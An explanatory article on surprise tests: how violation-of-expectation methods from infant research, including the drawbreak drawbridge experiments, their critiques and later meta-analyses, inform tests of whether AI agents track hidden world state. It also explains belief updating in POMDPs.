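# Testing whether AI agents track the world by changing it unexpectedly

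## What a surprise test is meant to show

In a surprise test, a researcher makes something unexpected happen and infers from an observer's reaction what the observer had expected. Developmental psychologists worked out the method on infants, who cannot report their expectations in words, and AI researchers now apply it to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that acts in an environment over many steps, choosing each action after reading the results of earlier ones. It might edit files, book appointments or move through a simulated room. The test is meant to show whether an agent that finished a task kept track of the environment throughout, including the parts it could not see, or produced steps that fitted the text before them in an environment that happened to behave as such environments usually do.

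Success rates alone cannot show whether an agent tracks the world, because an agent that doesn't can also succeed as long as nothing unusual happens. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high score on a reward-based benchmark can come from a memorised policy, a fixed habit of action, with no general grasp of how the environment works. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks for language-model agents. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 94.5% of attempts at a set of 140 computer-terminal tasks, and Kimi-2.6 in 92.7%. The researchers then altered each environment so that one unstated assumption behind a successful solution no longer held, while the task stayed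 the same and remained solvable. GPT-5.4-mini fell to 61.9%, well below Kimi-2.6 at 74.7%.

### The basic terms

Most of these agents are language models run by software called a harness, which passes the model its observations, carries out its actions and controls how much history it sees. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The model's context is the text and images it can read at a given step, usually the instructions and recent history. Its size is limited, so harnesses trim it. In compaction, a common technique that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes, the model summarises the history when it nears the limit, and the harness starts a fresh context from the summary. If an agent then overlooks a moved file, the reason may be that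 the summary left the file out.

The world state is the actual condition of the environment at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message says that a flight is booked, but the world state includes a reservation only if one exists in the database. The agent's context can also stop matching the world state through no fault of the agent. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) treats every tool result as a snapshot that may be out of date as soon as someone modifies the underlying record. In the clinic-booking tasks of *EnvOS* (2026), a value changes after the agent reads it but before the agent acts on it.

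A world model is whatever in a system lets it infer the unseen state of the world and predict how actions and events will change it. It can take any form, such as an explicit table or a pattern of activations inside a neural network. A world model is persistent if it both keeps and updates its account of a thing while the thing is out of view. An agent that remembers seeing a cup in a cupboard, but doesn't account for somebody having since emptied the cupboard, keeps the memory but fails to update it.

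### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment is in a state s that the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation o with probability Z(o | s′, a). This observation usually reveals only part of the new state. In real deployments the hidden state is enormous. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working in a company's digital workspace, where the state may include millions of files and documents, along with service configurations and system logs. The agent observes only one updated record, a success message or an error.

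Since the agent cannot see s, the best it can do is hold a belief: a probability distribution b over the possible hidden states. Bayes' rule updates the belief in two steps, which Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out as prediction and correction. Prediction carries the old belief forward through whatever the action and the passage of time may have done:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

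Correction weights each possible state by how well it accounts for the new observation, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all states)

Suppose someone has put a cup in one of two cupboards, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the upper one. The agent waits an hour, during which there is a 0.2 chance that someone moves the cup to the other cupboard. It should then predict a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for the upper cupboard and 0.26 for the lower. Next, a sensor that is correct 80% of the time indicates "lower". Multiplying each probability by the chance of that reading gives 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.148 for upper and 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208 for lower. Dividing each by their sum, 0.356, gives 0.42 for upper and 0.58 for lower, so the agent should open the lower cupboard first.

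The sum is the probability that the agent's belief gave, in advance, to the reading "lower", so a smaller sum means a more unexpected reading. The example also shows what persistence contributes. An agent that skipped the prediction step would weigh 0.2 × 0.9 against 0.8 × 0.1 and get 0.69 for the upper cupboard, so the same reading would lead it to choose the opposite door. The prediction step is easy to leave out by mistake, and Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper did so.

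### World tracking and context consistency

On the world-tracking account, a competent agent holds some estimate of the hidden state, updates it as events unfold, and acts on it. The best argument for this is mathematical. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices alone then determine the environment's transition probabilities P, with an error of at most

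√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals, in which it must commit to one of two incompatible outcomes. A competent agent tends to pick the likelier one, so its choices over many such goals reveal the probabilities. For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 when n is 51. When n is 2, the bound is 0.75, which is no constraint, so the result depends on the agent being competent at long-range goals.

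That theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumption, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, derives a related result for memory. Nayebi considers two histories that end in the same observation, such as a pair of closed cupboard doors, but call for opposite, confident bets about what will happen next. An agent whose memory treats the histories alike must bet badly in at least one of them, so an agent that performs well on average cannot have such a memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that have to work in several environments without being told which one they are in.

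These are strong results, but they hold only under certain conditions. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed over time, so it doesn't cover a task whose rules an experimenter changes halfway through. The theorems therefore make it reasonable to expect very capable agents to have world models in familiar environments, but they don't establish whether a particular agent will register a particular change.

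The rival account explains the agent's behavior by context consistency, which is the agreement of a new observation with what the context already contains. A system can check this agreement without inferring the state of the world. On this account, the agent is continuing a text, and its next command fits because training has taught it what usually follows what. When an observation contradicts an earlier line, the agent remarks on the contradiction because a remark would usually come next in such a text. The account is compatible with capable agents, because new tool results keep entering the context, so steps that fit the context will also fit the world in most tasks.

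Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, trace the problem to training. Language models learn to predict tokens, and nothing in that objective requires their internal structure to follow the dynamics of an environment. Text also loses information about the world, since different states can produce the same words. They acknowledge that other researchers have found representations of objects and spatial relations inside language models, but regard this structure as fragile and not guaranteed. Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that agents accumulate text rather than probability, so two histories that justify the same belief can lead a language model to different actions merely because the wording differs.

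Yet they also concede that the belief is a function of the history. A model with the whole history in its context therefore has all the information in the belief, and could work out the state whenever it needed to. Some evidence suggests that language models do something similar. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about objects in seven boxes, then instructions that added, removed or moved objects, and asked what one box contained. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the last word of the question. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object scored below 0.3 on the objects that the text had mentioned, where chance was about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box asked about reached nearly 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The model worked out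 the contents of one box after the question specified it, rather than keeping a running inventory. The models in this study are older and smaller than those behind current agents, so the finding may not apply to those.

There is a good case that reconstructing the state on demand counts as having a world model. Nayebi applies the term "predictive world model" to any internal mechanism sufficient to determine how likely future observations are under possible actions. Neither this definition nor the one above specifies when the computation must take place. The reconstruction does have to get the state right, which is harder than finding the relevant sentence. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports on dialogues in which a user changes an earlier request. Probes could read both the old value and the new one from the models' activations, with accuracies of roughly 0.87 to 0.94, but a similar readout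 of which value currently applied stayed near chance. This reflects a limit of the probes as much as of the models, and the larger models did better when they had to choose the valid value themselves. In the box experiments, Tang and colleagues found that models handle removal with a tag that suppresses the removed object for every box, not just the one it was removed from. They predicted errors from this shortcut and then observed them. Reconstruction is also limited to what the harness has left in the context.

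The two accounts therefore differ on whether the agent forms and uses an estimate of the world state, even briefly. An agent that rebuilds this estimate at each step and then discards it still counts as tracking the world.

### The logic of the test

A surprise test, which psychologists call a violation-of-expectation experiment, checks whether an observer holds a particular expectation. The experimenter deliberately changes the environment in a way that violates the expectation (a perturbation) and measures how the observer reacts. The experimenter then compares that reaction with the reaction to a matched control, which is as similar as possible but has no violation. "Surprise" here means a measured reaction, such as longer looking, a larger prediction error or a change of plan, and doesn't imply that the observer feels anything.

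*LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a small neural network that learns to predict scenes from pixels, and tests it on three versions of the same kind of simulated episode. One version is undisturbed, in another an object abruptly changes colour, and in the third an object jumps to a random position. The colour change serves as a control because it is as sudden as the jump but doesn't violate physical continuity. A model that reacts equally to both may be registering only that pixels changed. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) later compared this model with a new one on 100 matched events per task. In a two-room navigation task, the older model reacted about equally to the jump and the colour change, while the newer one reacted far more strongly to the jump. A test using only the jump would have suggested that both models detect impossible motion.

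A reaction is evidence for world tracking only to the extent that world tracking predicts it better than context consistency does. Suppose a reader starts out giving each account a probability of 0.5, and world tracking predicts a reaction with probability 0.9. If context consistency predicts the same reaction with probability 0.8, then by Bayes' rule, observing it raises the probability of world tracking only to 0.53. If context consistency predicts it with probability 0.1, the probability of world tracking rises to 0.90. An informative test therefore needs a change for which the two accounts predict different reactions, and many natural perturbations don't meet this requirement. For example, if an agent reads that an appointment is at ten, later reads that it is at eleven, and comments on the difference, both accounts predict the comment because both times are in the context.

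The absence of a reaction is just as ambiguous. An agent may continue with a failing plan because it did not notice the change, or because it noticed but could not cope. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a disclosure condition, a version of each altered task in which the instructions state what has changed but not how to respond. Any performance that agents regain under disclosure was probably lost because they had trouble identifying the change.

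### Three targets of surprise

A reaction to a perturbation can reveal different things depending on what the perturbation violates. Some perturbations break a general regularity, as when an object jumps across a room. In the notation above, T assigns such an event a probability near zero whatever the agent believes about the current state. A system can learn such regularities in training, before it encounters the environment, and can detect a jump in full view from the last few frames. Persistence matters little unless the object is hidden when it jumps.

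Other perturbations violate a belief about this particular environment. Warrier and colleagues use the example of a cook who finds the knives in a different drawer. Knives may lie in any drawer, and T allows for someone moving them, but the cook expected them in the old one. Only an observer with some record of this kitchen has reason to be surprised, so such changes are the natural test of persistence. Surprise at these changes is also the most open to explanation by context consistency, because the old location is often still in the context and can be compared with the new one.

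An unusual but possible event contradicts neither a rule nor anything the agent had established. For example, Engländer and colleagues put a file containing a task's complete solution in the agent's working directory. Such a file is improbable, and the appropriate response is to investigate it. An agent that ignores it may have had no expectations for the file to violate, or it may have judged the file irrelevant or off limits.

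Actual experiments do not always fit neatly into one category. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a successful solution writes its output to a directory that it assumes is writable, and the altered version makes that directory read-only. The agent never observed that the directory was writable. It relied on what it had learned in training about how such systems usually behave, and read-only directories are fairly common. A good recovery there is evidence that the agent can diagnose a failed assumption, but provides little evidence about its memory of the environment.

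## The drawbridge experiment with infants

The surprise test grew out of the question of whether infants believe a toy still exists after they watch it disappear. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied this with a search test, in which an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth while the infant watches. Infants younger than about nine months do not try to lift the cloth, though they are able to lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that they lack object permanence, the belief that things continue to exist when out of view.

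Piaget knew of behaviour that seemed to count against this. Infants of four to nine months look further along the path of a moving object after losing sight of it, and they stretch out an arm after a toy they have dropped. He thought they were continuing an action without thinking of the object. He pointed out that if the continued action doesn't bring the toy back, the young infant tries nothing else, whereas an older infant who can't reach a ball behind a cushion will lift the cushion, pull it aside or grope behind it.

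Searching for a hidden toy takes more than knowing where it is. The infant must also move the cloth to reach the toy, and Piaget observed that infants first combine actions in this way at about nine months, the same age at which they begin to search. An infant who knows where the toy is but cannot combine the two actions therefore fails in the same way as one who has forgotten it. A disclosure condition cannot distinguish the two cases, because a five-month-old would not understand being told that the toy is under the cloth.

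In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried tests that didn't require infants to search for a hidden object. Five-month-olds reached for an object after the room went dark, and they looked back at a screen when a different object came out from behind it. But an infant reaching in the dark may only be finishing a reach that began in the light, and a glance back may only repeat an earlier glance. Bower also found that seven-week-olds respond differently to an object that gradually passes behind something than to one that dissolves or implodes. Infants see things pass behind other things every day and hardly ever see them implode, so familiarity with the usual way of disappearing would be enough to explain the difference. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) raised these objections in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* and designed a test to avoid them.

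### A screen that passes through a box

The test for object permanence relies on solidity, the principle that one solid object cannot pass through the space another occupies. A screen can swing freely over an empty floor, but the same swing is impossible when a box stands in its path. Because the screen hides the box as it rises, only an observer who still believes the box is there has reason to be surprised when the screen completes its swing.

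Twenty-one infants took part, with a mean age of 5 months and 12 days. Each sat on a parent's lap facing a display in which a hinged wooden screen lay flat on the floor. The screen could swing up and over, like a drawbridge, until it lay flat on the far side. The researchers first habituated the infants by repeating one event until it no longer held much of their attention. In this event, the screen swung back and forth through the full 180 degrees with no box present. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after two minutes of looking. Habituation ended once an infant's looking time over three consecutive trials had fallen to half or less of its level in the first three. All but one infant reached this criterion within the 14-trial limit, after 7.35 trials on average.

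The researchers then put a bright yellow box behind the screen, showed it to the infant twice for three seconds each time, and alternated two test events over three pairs of trials. In the possible event, the screen rose and hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen reached the box and kept going until it lay flat where the box should have been, then swung back to reveal the box intact. The illusion depended on a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen with no box behind it. When the first screen reached the box, the experimenters switched the lights so that the infant saw the second screen finish the movement. They did the same during habituation so that the flicker would not be new in the test. Observers who could not see the events watched the infant through peepholes and timed how long it looked.

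Before the test, the infants watched the screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The impossible event repeats this swing, while the possible event shows a new, shorter one. Habituated infants normally look longer at something new, so novelty alone predicts longer looking at the possible event. A check on whether the screen is moving as it has so far, which is the nearest thing here to context consistency, predicts the same. Only an observer who combines the rule about solid objects with a record of the box should find the familiar swing stranger than the new one.

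The infants looked longer at the impossible event in all three pairs of trials, whichever event came first. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in ten thousand. To check whether infants simply prefer a long swing to a short one, the researchers tested 22 other infants using the same procedure but with the box beside the screen's path, where neither movement was impossible. These infants showed no overall preference. However, those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. The main result is striking because novelty should have drawn infants to the shorter swing, but that swing drew no extra looking overall in the control. The effect of novelty was therefore either weak in this apparatus or offset by an opposite effect of about the same strength.

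In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants and with a control that had no box. The shorter swing now covered 112 degrees, or 135 in the last experiment, where a Mr. Potato Head toy replaced the box. "Fast habituators" are infants who reached the criterion in six or seven trials.

| Mean age in the experiment | Group | Infants | Mean looking, full swing | Mean looking, shorter swing |
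|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months 14 days | Box behind the screen | 12 | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 4 months 14 days | No box | 12 | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3 months 24 days | Box, fast habituators | 9 | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
| 3 months 24 days | Box, slow habituators | 11 | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |
| 3 months 15 days | Toy, fast habituators | 12 | 22.0 s | 14.2 s |
| 3 months 15 days | Toy, slow habituators | 12 | 23.2 s | 26.4 s |

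Among the older infants, the box group differed significantly from the no-box group. The younger infants as a whole showed no significant preference. Baillargeon noticed that their average seemed to mix two patterns, so she divided them by how fast they had habituated. A division chosen after seeing the results can easily make noise look like a finding, so she correctly checked it by testing 24 new infants. She divided them by the same criterion and got the same pattern. Still, the evidence for object permanence at three and a half months comes from about half of the infants she tested at that age.

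### Lean explanations

Baillargeon and her colleagues interpreted these results as showing that the infants knew the box was still there and that the screen should stop. This is a rich interpretation, which explains a reaction by knowledge of the world. A lean interpretation explains the same reaction by simpler causes, such as novelty or familiarity. Critics proposed several lean interpretations, and around 1999 and 2000 they ran their own drawbridge experiments.

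The simplest proposal is that infants prefer more motion. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The drawbridge phenomenon*, left out the habituation phase. Their infants looked longer at the full swing when a box stood in the way, as in the original experiment, but they did so by about as much when there was no box. Infants do therefore prefer the longer movement, but this may not explain the original result, because the original infants had watched the full swing many times before the test, which could have worn the preference away. Infants in Baillargeon's no-box control showed no sign of the preference, while those in the box group, after the same habituation, looked at the full swing for 11.5 seconds longer. The motion account works only if the arrival of a new object restores the preference. The 1985 control counts against that, since those infants also saw a new box and showed no lasting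 preference, but they did show a brief one in their first pair of trials, which gives the account some support.

A more serious difficulty is that infants do not always prefer what is new. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes a 1982 experiment by Rose and colleagues. They let infants look at an object for a set time, then paired it with a different one. At three and a half months, infants preferred the familiar object after 10 seconds of exposure and the new one after 30. At six and a half months, the switch came between 5 and 15 seconds. The usual explanation is that infants finish taking in one thing before moving on to another. In the drawbridge experiment, infants had already seen the full swing repeatedly, so novelty could not explain why they looked longer at the impossible event. But if they had not finished taking in the swing,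 they would have looked longer at that event simply because it was familiar.

In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tried to separate the effects of familiarity and impossibility by varying what infants saw first. Some infants habituated to the full swing with no block, some to the short swing stopping at a block, and some to the full swing passing through a block. All then saw the same set of test events. If impossibility matters, infants should look at the impossible event for longer than its novelty or familiarity would predict. The researchers found that looking times depended on how the test event related to what the infants had seen first, and that impossibility had no additional effect. In a second experiment, infants given three familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than infants given seven.

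Margoni and colleagues answer the familiarity account by pointing to the infants who habituated slowly in the 1987 experiment. These infants had the most left to take in, so if the account were right, they should have been the most likely to look longer at the familiar full swing. Instead, only the fast habituators did. Another reply comes from tests with no earlier trials, where neither event could have become familiar. In a 1993 experiment by Needham and Baillargeon, a hand released a box either on a platform or in mid-air, and the box stayed where it was in both cases. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the box in mid-air, but not if the hand kept hold of it.

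Neither reply rules out the lean interpretation of the drawbridge experiment. The slow habituators' results are hard to explain by familiarity, but these infants were also fussier during the test, and they may have shown no preference because they were tired. The mid-air experiment shows that infants react to some violations without any familiarisation, but it involves no hidden object. When Rivera and colleagues ran the drawbridge experiment without habituation, the box made no difference.

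Another proposal, which the psychologist Marshall Haith discussed in 1998, is that a sensory trace of the box lingers after the screen has covered it. The infant would then react to a clash between the moving screen and this trace, without any belief about a hidden object. In the 1985 experiment, the trace would have had to last about three seconds, from when the box disappeared until the screen reached its position. *Reasoning about a hidden object after a delay* (Luo, Baillargeon and colleagues, 2003) reported that five-month-olds still reacted to an impossible interaction between a visible object and a hidden one after three or four minutes, even though they had never seen the two objects together. A sensory trace is not a plausible explanation for that result. The term could be broadened to include any stored information about the hidden object's place and size, but such a trace would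 function as a memory, and the lean account would no longer differ in substance from the rich one.

The drawbridge experiment tests only half of persistence, as the previous section describes it, because it cannot show updating. The box appears to stay in one place throughout, so an infant who only remembers the box's last position does as well as one who would follow a change behind the screen.

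Lean explanations can also become more complicated than the knowledge they replace. In a 1987 experiment by Baillargeon and Graber, a toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half and did not appear in the window. Infants aged five and a half months looked longer when the rabbit was tall enough that it should have appeared than when it was too short. Bogartz and colleagues suggested in 1997 that infants watched the rabbit's face and took in only a thin strip of the screen at that height. The strip included part of the window, which was new to them, only when the rabbit was tall. Margoni and colleagues object that this explanation requires infants never to look up at the window, which was about seven times as large as the rabbit's face, even when the screen was the only thing to look at.

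An experiment provides a better objection to the strip account. Infants who first saw two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, did not look longer at the tall-rabbit event, presumably because two rabbits, one on each side of the window, would explain it. The strip account doesn't explain why seeing two rabbits first would matter, since the window was just as new as before. This kind of control keeps the test event the same but changes what an observer can infer about the hidden part of the scene.

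The most ambitious lean account is a mathematical model that Schöner and Thelen published in 2006. According to *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022), the model reproduces the drawbridge results of 1985 and 1987 using only activation and inhibition, without any concept of an object. It also accounts for order effects, such as the extra looking at the full swing by infants who saw it first. This counts somewhat in its favor, because Baillargeon had set those effects aside as common in infant research and of little theoretical interest. The model shows that the drawbridge data do not require object permanence. To replace the rich interpretation more generally, it would also have to explain why a glimpse of a second rabbit makes infants lose interest in an empty window.

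### From looking to belief

Paulus would abandon the method altogether. He ranks techniques based on looking time by how many assumptions each one needs. If an infant prefers one of two pictures, it follows almost directly that the infant can tell them apart. A surprise test needs two further steps, from longer looking to surprise and from surprise to a specific piece of knowledge, and he considers both weak. People also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and they can be surprised without having the knowledge the researcher has in mind. We can usually ask adults, or judge from the wider situation, but we can do neither with an infant in a laboratory.

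Paulus also doubts that infants have these competences, because so few of them appear in anything else infants do. Researchers have credited infants with understanding stable dominance relations, yet infants don't form hierarchies. Children several years older sometimes fail tests of the same knowledge when they have to search or answer aloud. Defenders reply that those tests demand too much, and Paulus asks how anyone could refute that reply.

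Margoni and colleagues report that young infants can keep track of a hidden object, as surprise tests indicate, and can perform a two-step action to get a visible one, but lack the resources to do both at once. This would explain why they fail Piaget's search test, which requires both. The explanation is testable because each ability can be measured alone. It also implies that the search test measures how well infants handle the two demands together, much as a long task measures how well an AI agent handles several demands at once.

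Stahl and Kibbe (2022) offer a broader defence in *Great expectations*. They complain that critics explain experiments one at a time, with a different lean account for each, and never account for the pattern across all of them. The pattern holds across several measures. When a screen dropped to reveal one object where there should have been two, infants looked longer, and recordings of their brain activity showed a frontal response that researchers associate with detecting errors. Infants also explore objects that have behaved impossibly. In a study by Kibbe and Leslie, six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face had become a ball, or the reverse. They did not look longer when the face was upside down, although the face and ball looked as different as before.

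This evidence makes it hard to argue that infants look longer only because an event is visually striking, but it does less to establish what they believed. An error signal in the brain shows that an observation failed to match something, which could be a rich model of hidden objects or a narrow habit of perception. Stahl and Kibbe allow that infants may respond differently to two events for reasons other than surprise, and that some published effects may not be real. For example, attempts to confirm that infants understand other people's false beliefs have had mixed results.

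One finding does support the view that infants react to broken expectations rather than mere strangeness. According to Margoni and colleagues, infants of seven and a half months look longer when a box stays balanced with only the middle third of its base on a support. This is physically possible, but infants at that age seem to expect a box to fall unless at least half of its base is supported, and they react when this mistaken rule is broken. A reaction can therefore be good evidence of an expectation without showing that the expectation is correct.

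A separate problem is that in a few experiments, infants looked longer at the event they should have expected. In 2003, Kuhlmeier and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a circle that one shape had helped and another had hindered, and the infants looked longer when the circle approached the helper. Margoni and colleagues suggest that because the shapes had no faces, infants may have been unsure which way they were facing, and that the less demanding event was easier to follow while they worked this out. When later experiments gave the characters eyes, infants looked longer at the unexpected event, as they usually do. For other reversals, the suggested causes are wariness of a bad character and avoidance of a distressing scene. Margoni and colleagues rightly call these suggestions tentative, because with enough of them any result can count as evidence of an expectation. Critics can likewise explain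 longer looking at a repeated event by familiarity and longer looking at a changed one by novelty, unless they say beforehand which to expect.

### Separating two kinds of novelty

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested whether infants' surprise is only a reaction to visual change, in which case anything that strengthens one should strengthen the other. Their meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, covers 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, drawn from 33 published and unpublished papers. The studies concern expectations about objects and about people's or characters' actions, and do not include the drawbridge experiments.

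From each study the researchers took average looking times at three points: the last trial before the test, the first expected event and the first unexpected event. They then computed two differences:

perceptual novelty = looking at the expected event − looking at the last trial before the test

violation of expectation = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

The expected event always contained something visually new, so the perceptual difference measures the response to a change that breaks no rule. The unexpected event was never visually newer than the expected one, so visual novelty does not easily explain any extra looking at it.

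Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the new but expected event than at the last familiar one, and 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. In standardised units, which divide a difference by the spread of looking times, the effects were 0.24 for perceptual novelty (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.37) and 0.29 for violation of expectation (0.21 to 0.37). The two effects did not differ significantly. Small studies with weak or negative results seemed to be missing. Two methods of correcting for this reduced the violation effect to 0.17 and 0.23, both still reliably above zero.

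The perceptual novelty effect and the violation effect varied with different factors, which matters more here than their sizes. Studies that habituated infants fully, instead of giving them a fixed number of trials, found a larger perceptual novelty effect but not a larger violation effect. Studies of older infants found a smaller violation effect but no difference in the perceptual novelty effect. In data from individual infants, those who habituated faster recovered more interest in what was visually new, but not in what was unexpected. These differences are hard to explain if a single process produces both effects.

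Kunin and colleagues also compared studies in which the unexpected event looked more familiar than the expected one, as in the drawbridge experiment, with studies in which both events were equally new. A lingering preference for the familiar should make the effect larger in the first group, but they found no significant difference. Incomplete habituation is therefore unlikely to explain the literature as a whole, though it could still contribute to the drawbridge result. Among Baillargeon's youngest infants, fast habituators showed the violation effect and slow ones did not, but in the individual data from this much larger collection, the speed of habituation did not predict the effect. Her contrast may hold only for very young infants, or it may have been partly luck.

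The effect of age in the meta-analysis is hard to interpret because the studies differed in many ways at once, and researchers may well design simpler displays for younger infants. More importantly, the result supports two partly separate influences on looking but doesn't show how rich the second one is. An infant with a narrow rule about rolling balls and an infant with a general understanding of solid objects could both contribute to an average of 0.29.

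Researchers also can't infer much about any one infant from an effect of that size, even if the average difference between groups is reliable. If looking times followed bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen look at an unexpected event would be longer than a randomly chosen look at an expected one only about 58% of the time, so classifying individual infants would be close to guesswork.

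Small samples cannot resolve effects like these, so infant researchers have begun to collaborate across laboratories in a network called ManyBabies. The standard model predicts when infants will switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, and a proper test of it has to vary age, length of exposure and complexity of the display together. *Lessons Learned From ManyBabies 1* estimates that this takes between 8 and 27 conditions, more than any single laboratory would take on. *ManyBabies 5* set out to test the model's predictions on a large scale, with a plan written before data collection. If the predictions hold, researchers will be able to say in advance whether familiarity should make infants in a given experiment look longer at the familiar display or the new one. If they fail, many explanations based on familiarity will lose their support, as will many designs meant to rule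 out those explanations.

Pooling data across laboratories has already weakened the evidence for one famous result. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, a coordinated study across many laboratories, found no such preference, with about 49% of infants choosing the helper. The study measured choice, not surprise, so it does not refute the drawbridge experiment or its successors. But the 2007 finding came from the same tradition of small samples and carefully staged displays, and it had been just as influential.

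### Questions for later experiments

The pitfalls in this literature apply equally to infants, to video models whose prediction error rises, and to agents that change their plans.

1. Could a simpler feature of the event produce the reaction? The full swing of the screen was impossible, but it also contained more motion. Moving the box out of the screen's path kept the motion and removed the violation.

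2. How familiar is each event by the time of the test, and which way should familiarity push? Repetition can make an observer lose interest in something or return to it. For a trained model, this history includes whatever it met in training as well as what it has just seen.

3. Which result would have counted against the expectation? If more reaction means surprise and less reaction means avoidance or overload, the experiment cannot fail. The researchers need to state the direction beforehand, or else confirm an unexpected one on new data, as Baillargeon did with the fast habituators.

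4. What connects the measure to a belief about the world? Longer looking shows that an observer distinguished two events. To get from there to a belief about something hidden, it helps to change only what the observer can infer about the hidden part, as the second rabbit did, and see whether the reaction changes with it.

5. Does the average describe the individuals? A group can show a reliable effect while many of its members show none, and a flat average can conceal opposite patterns. With AI agents the same question arises across models, tasks and repeated runs of a single model.

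## What infants do after an impossible event

An infant may look at a toy for seven seconds instead of five because it passed through a wall or because it hung in mid-air, and looking time alone doesn't distinguish the two. The infant's actions can help distinguish them because actions differ in kind as well as amount. If infants tend to drop the toy after seeing it hang in mid-air, but bang it on the table after seeing it pass through a wall, the difference is evidence of which expectation each event broke.

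### Banging and dropping

*Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) reports four experiments that tested for this contrast in 110 infants aged 11 months. The experiments used three events, each with an ordinary and an impossible ending. In the solidity event, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall whose top showed above the screen. The experimenter then removed the screen to reveal the toy on the near side of the wall or, impossibly, on the far side. In the continuity event, the experimenter hid a toy behind the left of two screens and revealed it behind that screen or, impossibly, behind the right one. In the support event, a toy slid along a surface and either stayed on it or, impossibly, went past the edge without falling.

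The toys were a car, a ball and a block. The researchers swapped the toys' roles between infants so that a general liking for cars could not produce the result. Each infant had only ten seconds to view the ending, and looking times did not differ between the ordinary and impossible versions, so later differences can't come from some infants having seen the toy for longer.

Forty infants took a learning test after the solidity or continuity event. The experimenter moved the toy up and down for 12 seconds while a sound, such as a squeak, played from a hidden source. The test used a sound because an infant cannot guess it from the toy's appearance. The toy and a new object then sat in silence for five seconds before moving together while the sound played again.

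learning score = share of looking at the toy during the sound − share of looking at the toy in silence

The subtraction removes any preference infants already had for the toy. Infants who had seen an impossible ending scored higher than those who had seen an ordinary one (P = 0.002), who showed no sign of having learned the sound. Another 20 infants saw an impossible ending but heard an unfamiliar sound at the test, and did not turn to the toy. Ten more saw a ball break the continuity rule and then had a lesson about a block. They learned nothing about the block, which suggests that the impossible event did not simply make infants more alert.

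The remaining 40 infants saw the solidity or support event, ten for each of the four endings, and then had a minute to play with the toy and a new object. They preferred the toy after an impossible ending (P = 0.027) but had no preference after an ordinary one. The researchers also counted bangs and drops, scaled the counts because a drop takes longer than a bang, and compared the two by subtraction. Infants who had seen the toy pass through the wall leaned more towards banging it than those who had seen the wall stop it (P = 0.029). Infants who had seen the toy hover leaned more towards dropping it than those who had seen it supported (P = 0.056). There was no such pattern in what infants did with the new object.

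Lean accounts such as novelty or excitement could explain why infants handle a toy more, but not why one violation leads to banging and the other to dropping. The statistical test of this crossover as a whole was convincing (P = 0.004). The evidence for each half is weaker, since each compares ten infants with ten others and the dropping half narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Both differences are about one standard deviation, but with groups this small the true values could be far smaller. The score is also relative, so it could shift towards banging if an infant simply dropped the toy less.

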